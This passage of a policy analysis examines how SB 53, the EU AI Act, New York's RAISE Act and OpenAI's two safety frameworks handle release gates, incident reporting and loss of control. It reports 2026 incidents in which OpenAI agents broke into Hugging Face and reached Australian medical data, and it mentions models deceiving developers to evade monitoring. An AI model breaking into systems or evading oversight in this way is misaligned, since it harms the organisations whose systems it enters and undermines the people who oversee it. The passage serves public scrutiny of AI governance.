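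The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft would have required a yearly outside audit from 2030, but the enacted version doesn't. The final law does protect staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a catastrophic danger. It doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators among those recipients. Companies must also give staff an anonymous way to report a danger internally.

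The fine is $1 million per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. That is less than a millionth of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking a promise in their framework but not for promising little. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

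SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the attack. Lehane now supports a requirement to notify an organisation promptly when a model under development breaks into its systems.

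The European Union comes closest to holding a gate of its own. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate the most capable models itself and to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission would usually be acting on one that people were already using.

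The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more detailed. A signatory has to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, explain the decision in a report to the AI Office and usually bring in independent evaluators. It can skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Research and testing before a model goes on the market are generally exempt from the Act, so the Act may not cover a prototype that escapes.

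The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version would have been the first American statute with something like a release gate, although the developer would still have made the initial judgment of the risk. The governor and legislature later agreed to remove the ban and bring the law closer to California's.

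### OpenAI's two rulebooks compared

In May 2026 OpenAI said its new *Frontier Governance Framework* applies "relevant parts" of the older Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. The two documents leave out different things.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (written for the law) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
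| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and a broader category for loss of control |
| Stages covered | Development, internal use and release | Release, and internal use only in some cases |
| Highest level | "Critical": development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards | "Tier 3": no separate duty to halt development |
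| Who decides on a launch | The chief executive or a designee, after staff advice | Not stated; refers readers to the Preparedness Framework |
| Changes to the text | No legal duty to explain them | OpenAI publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days |

The two definitions of the highest level of cyber ability are nearly identical. Both describe a model that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help. Yet only the voluntary framework requires halting development at that level.

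The SSC's only role in OpenAI's legal framework is to receive material updates to the text "for oversight". The framework doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release, which comes from the attorneys general's memorandum. For European purposes, it gives oversight of these risks to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, but it doesn't explain what happens if that board and the SSC disagree.

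OpenAI's legal framework refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary framework for details of how the company decides on deployments. A regulator could argue that this makes the appendix part of the document OpenAI must comply with. OpenAI could answer that it was only pointing readers to more information. If the regulator is right, a launch that skipped the staff group's review might break California law.

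The legal framework is also tentative about loss of control, the kind of failure that OpenAI had in 2026. It describes three tiers but calls them "exploratory", except for the parts on AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. A state would struggle to prove that OpenAI had ignored a threshold that OpenAI describes as unfinished.

### Investigations after the 2026 incidents

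California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is the most advanced public action, though no court had ruled on it by early December. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim directly seeks SB 53's penalties, but California's unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws. Choosing these claims makes sense if the attack falls outside SB 53's definition of an incident. It also lets the state ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI, which could matter far more than a $1 million fine.

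The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would test SB 53 more directly, but California doesn't seem to have announced any action on it.

OpenAI's agents gained access to Australian government medical data, and Jackson reports that the company seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. An investigator who starts that late relies heavily on the company's own logs. Regulators would have less to reconstruct if companies had to keep records of a gate's decisions from the start, including the decision to run a test.
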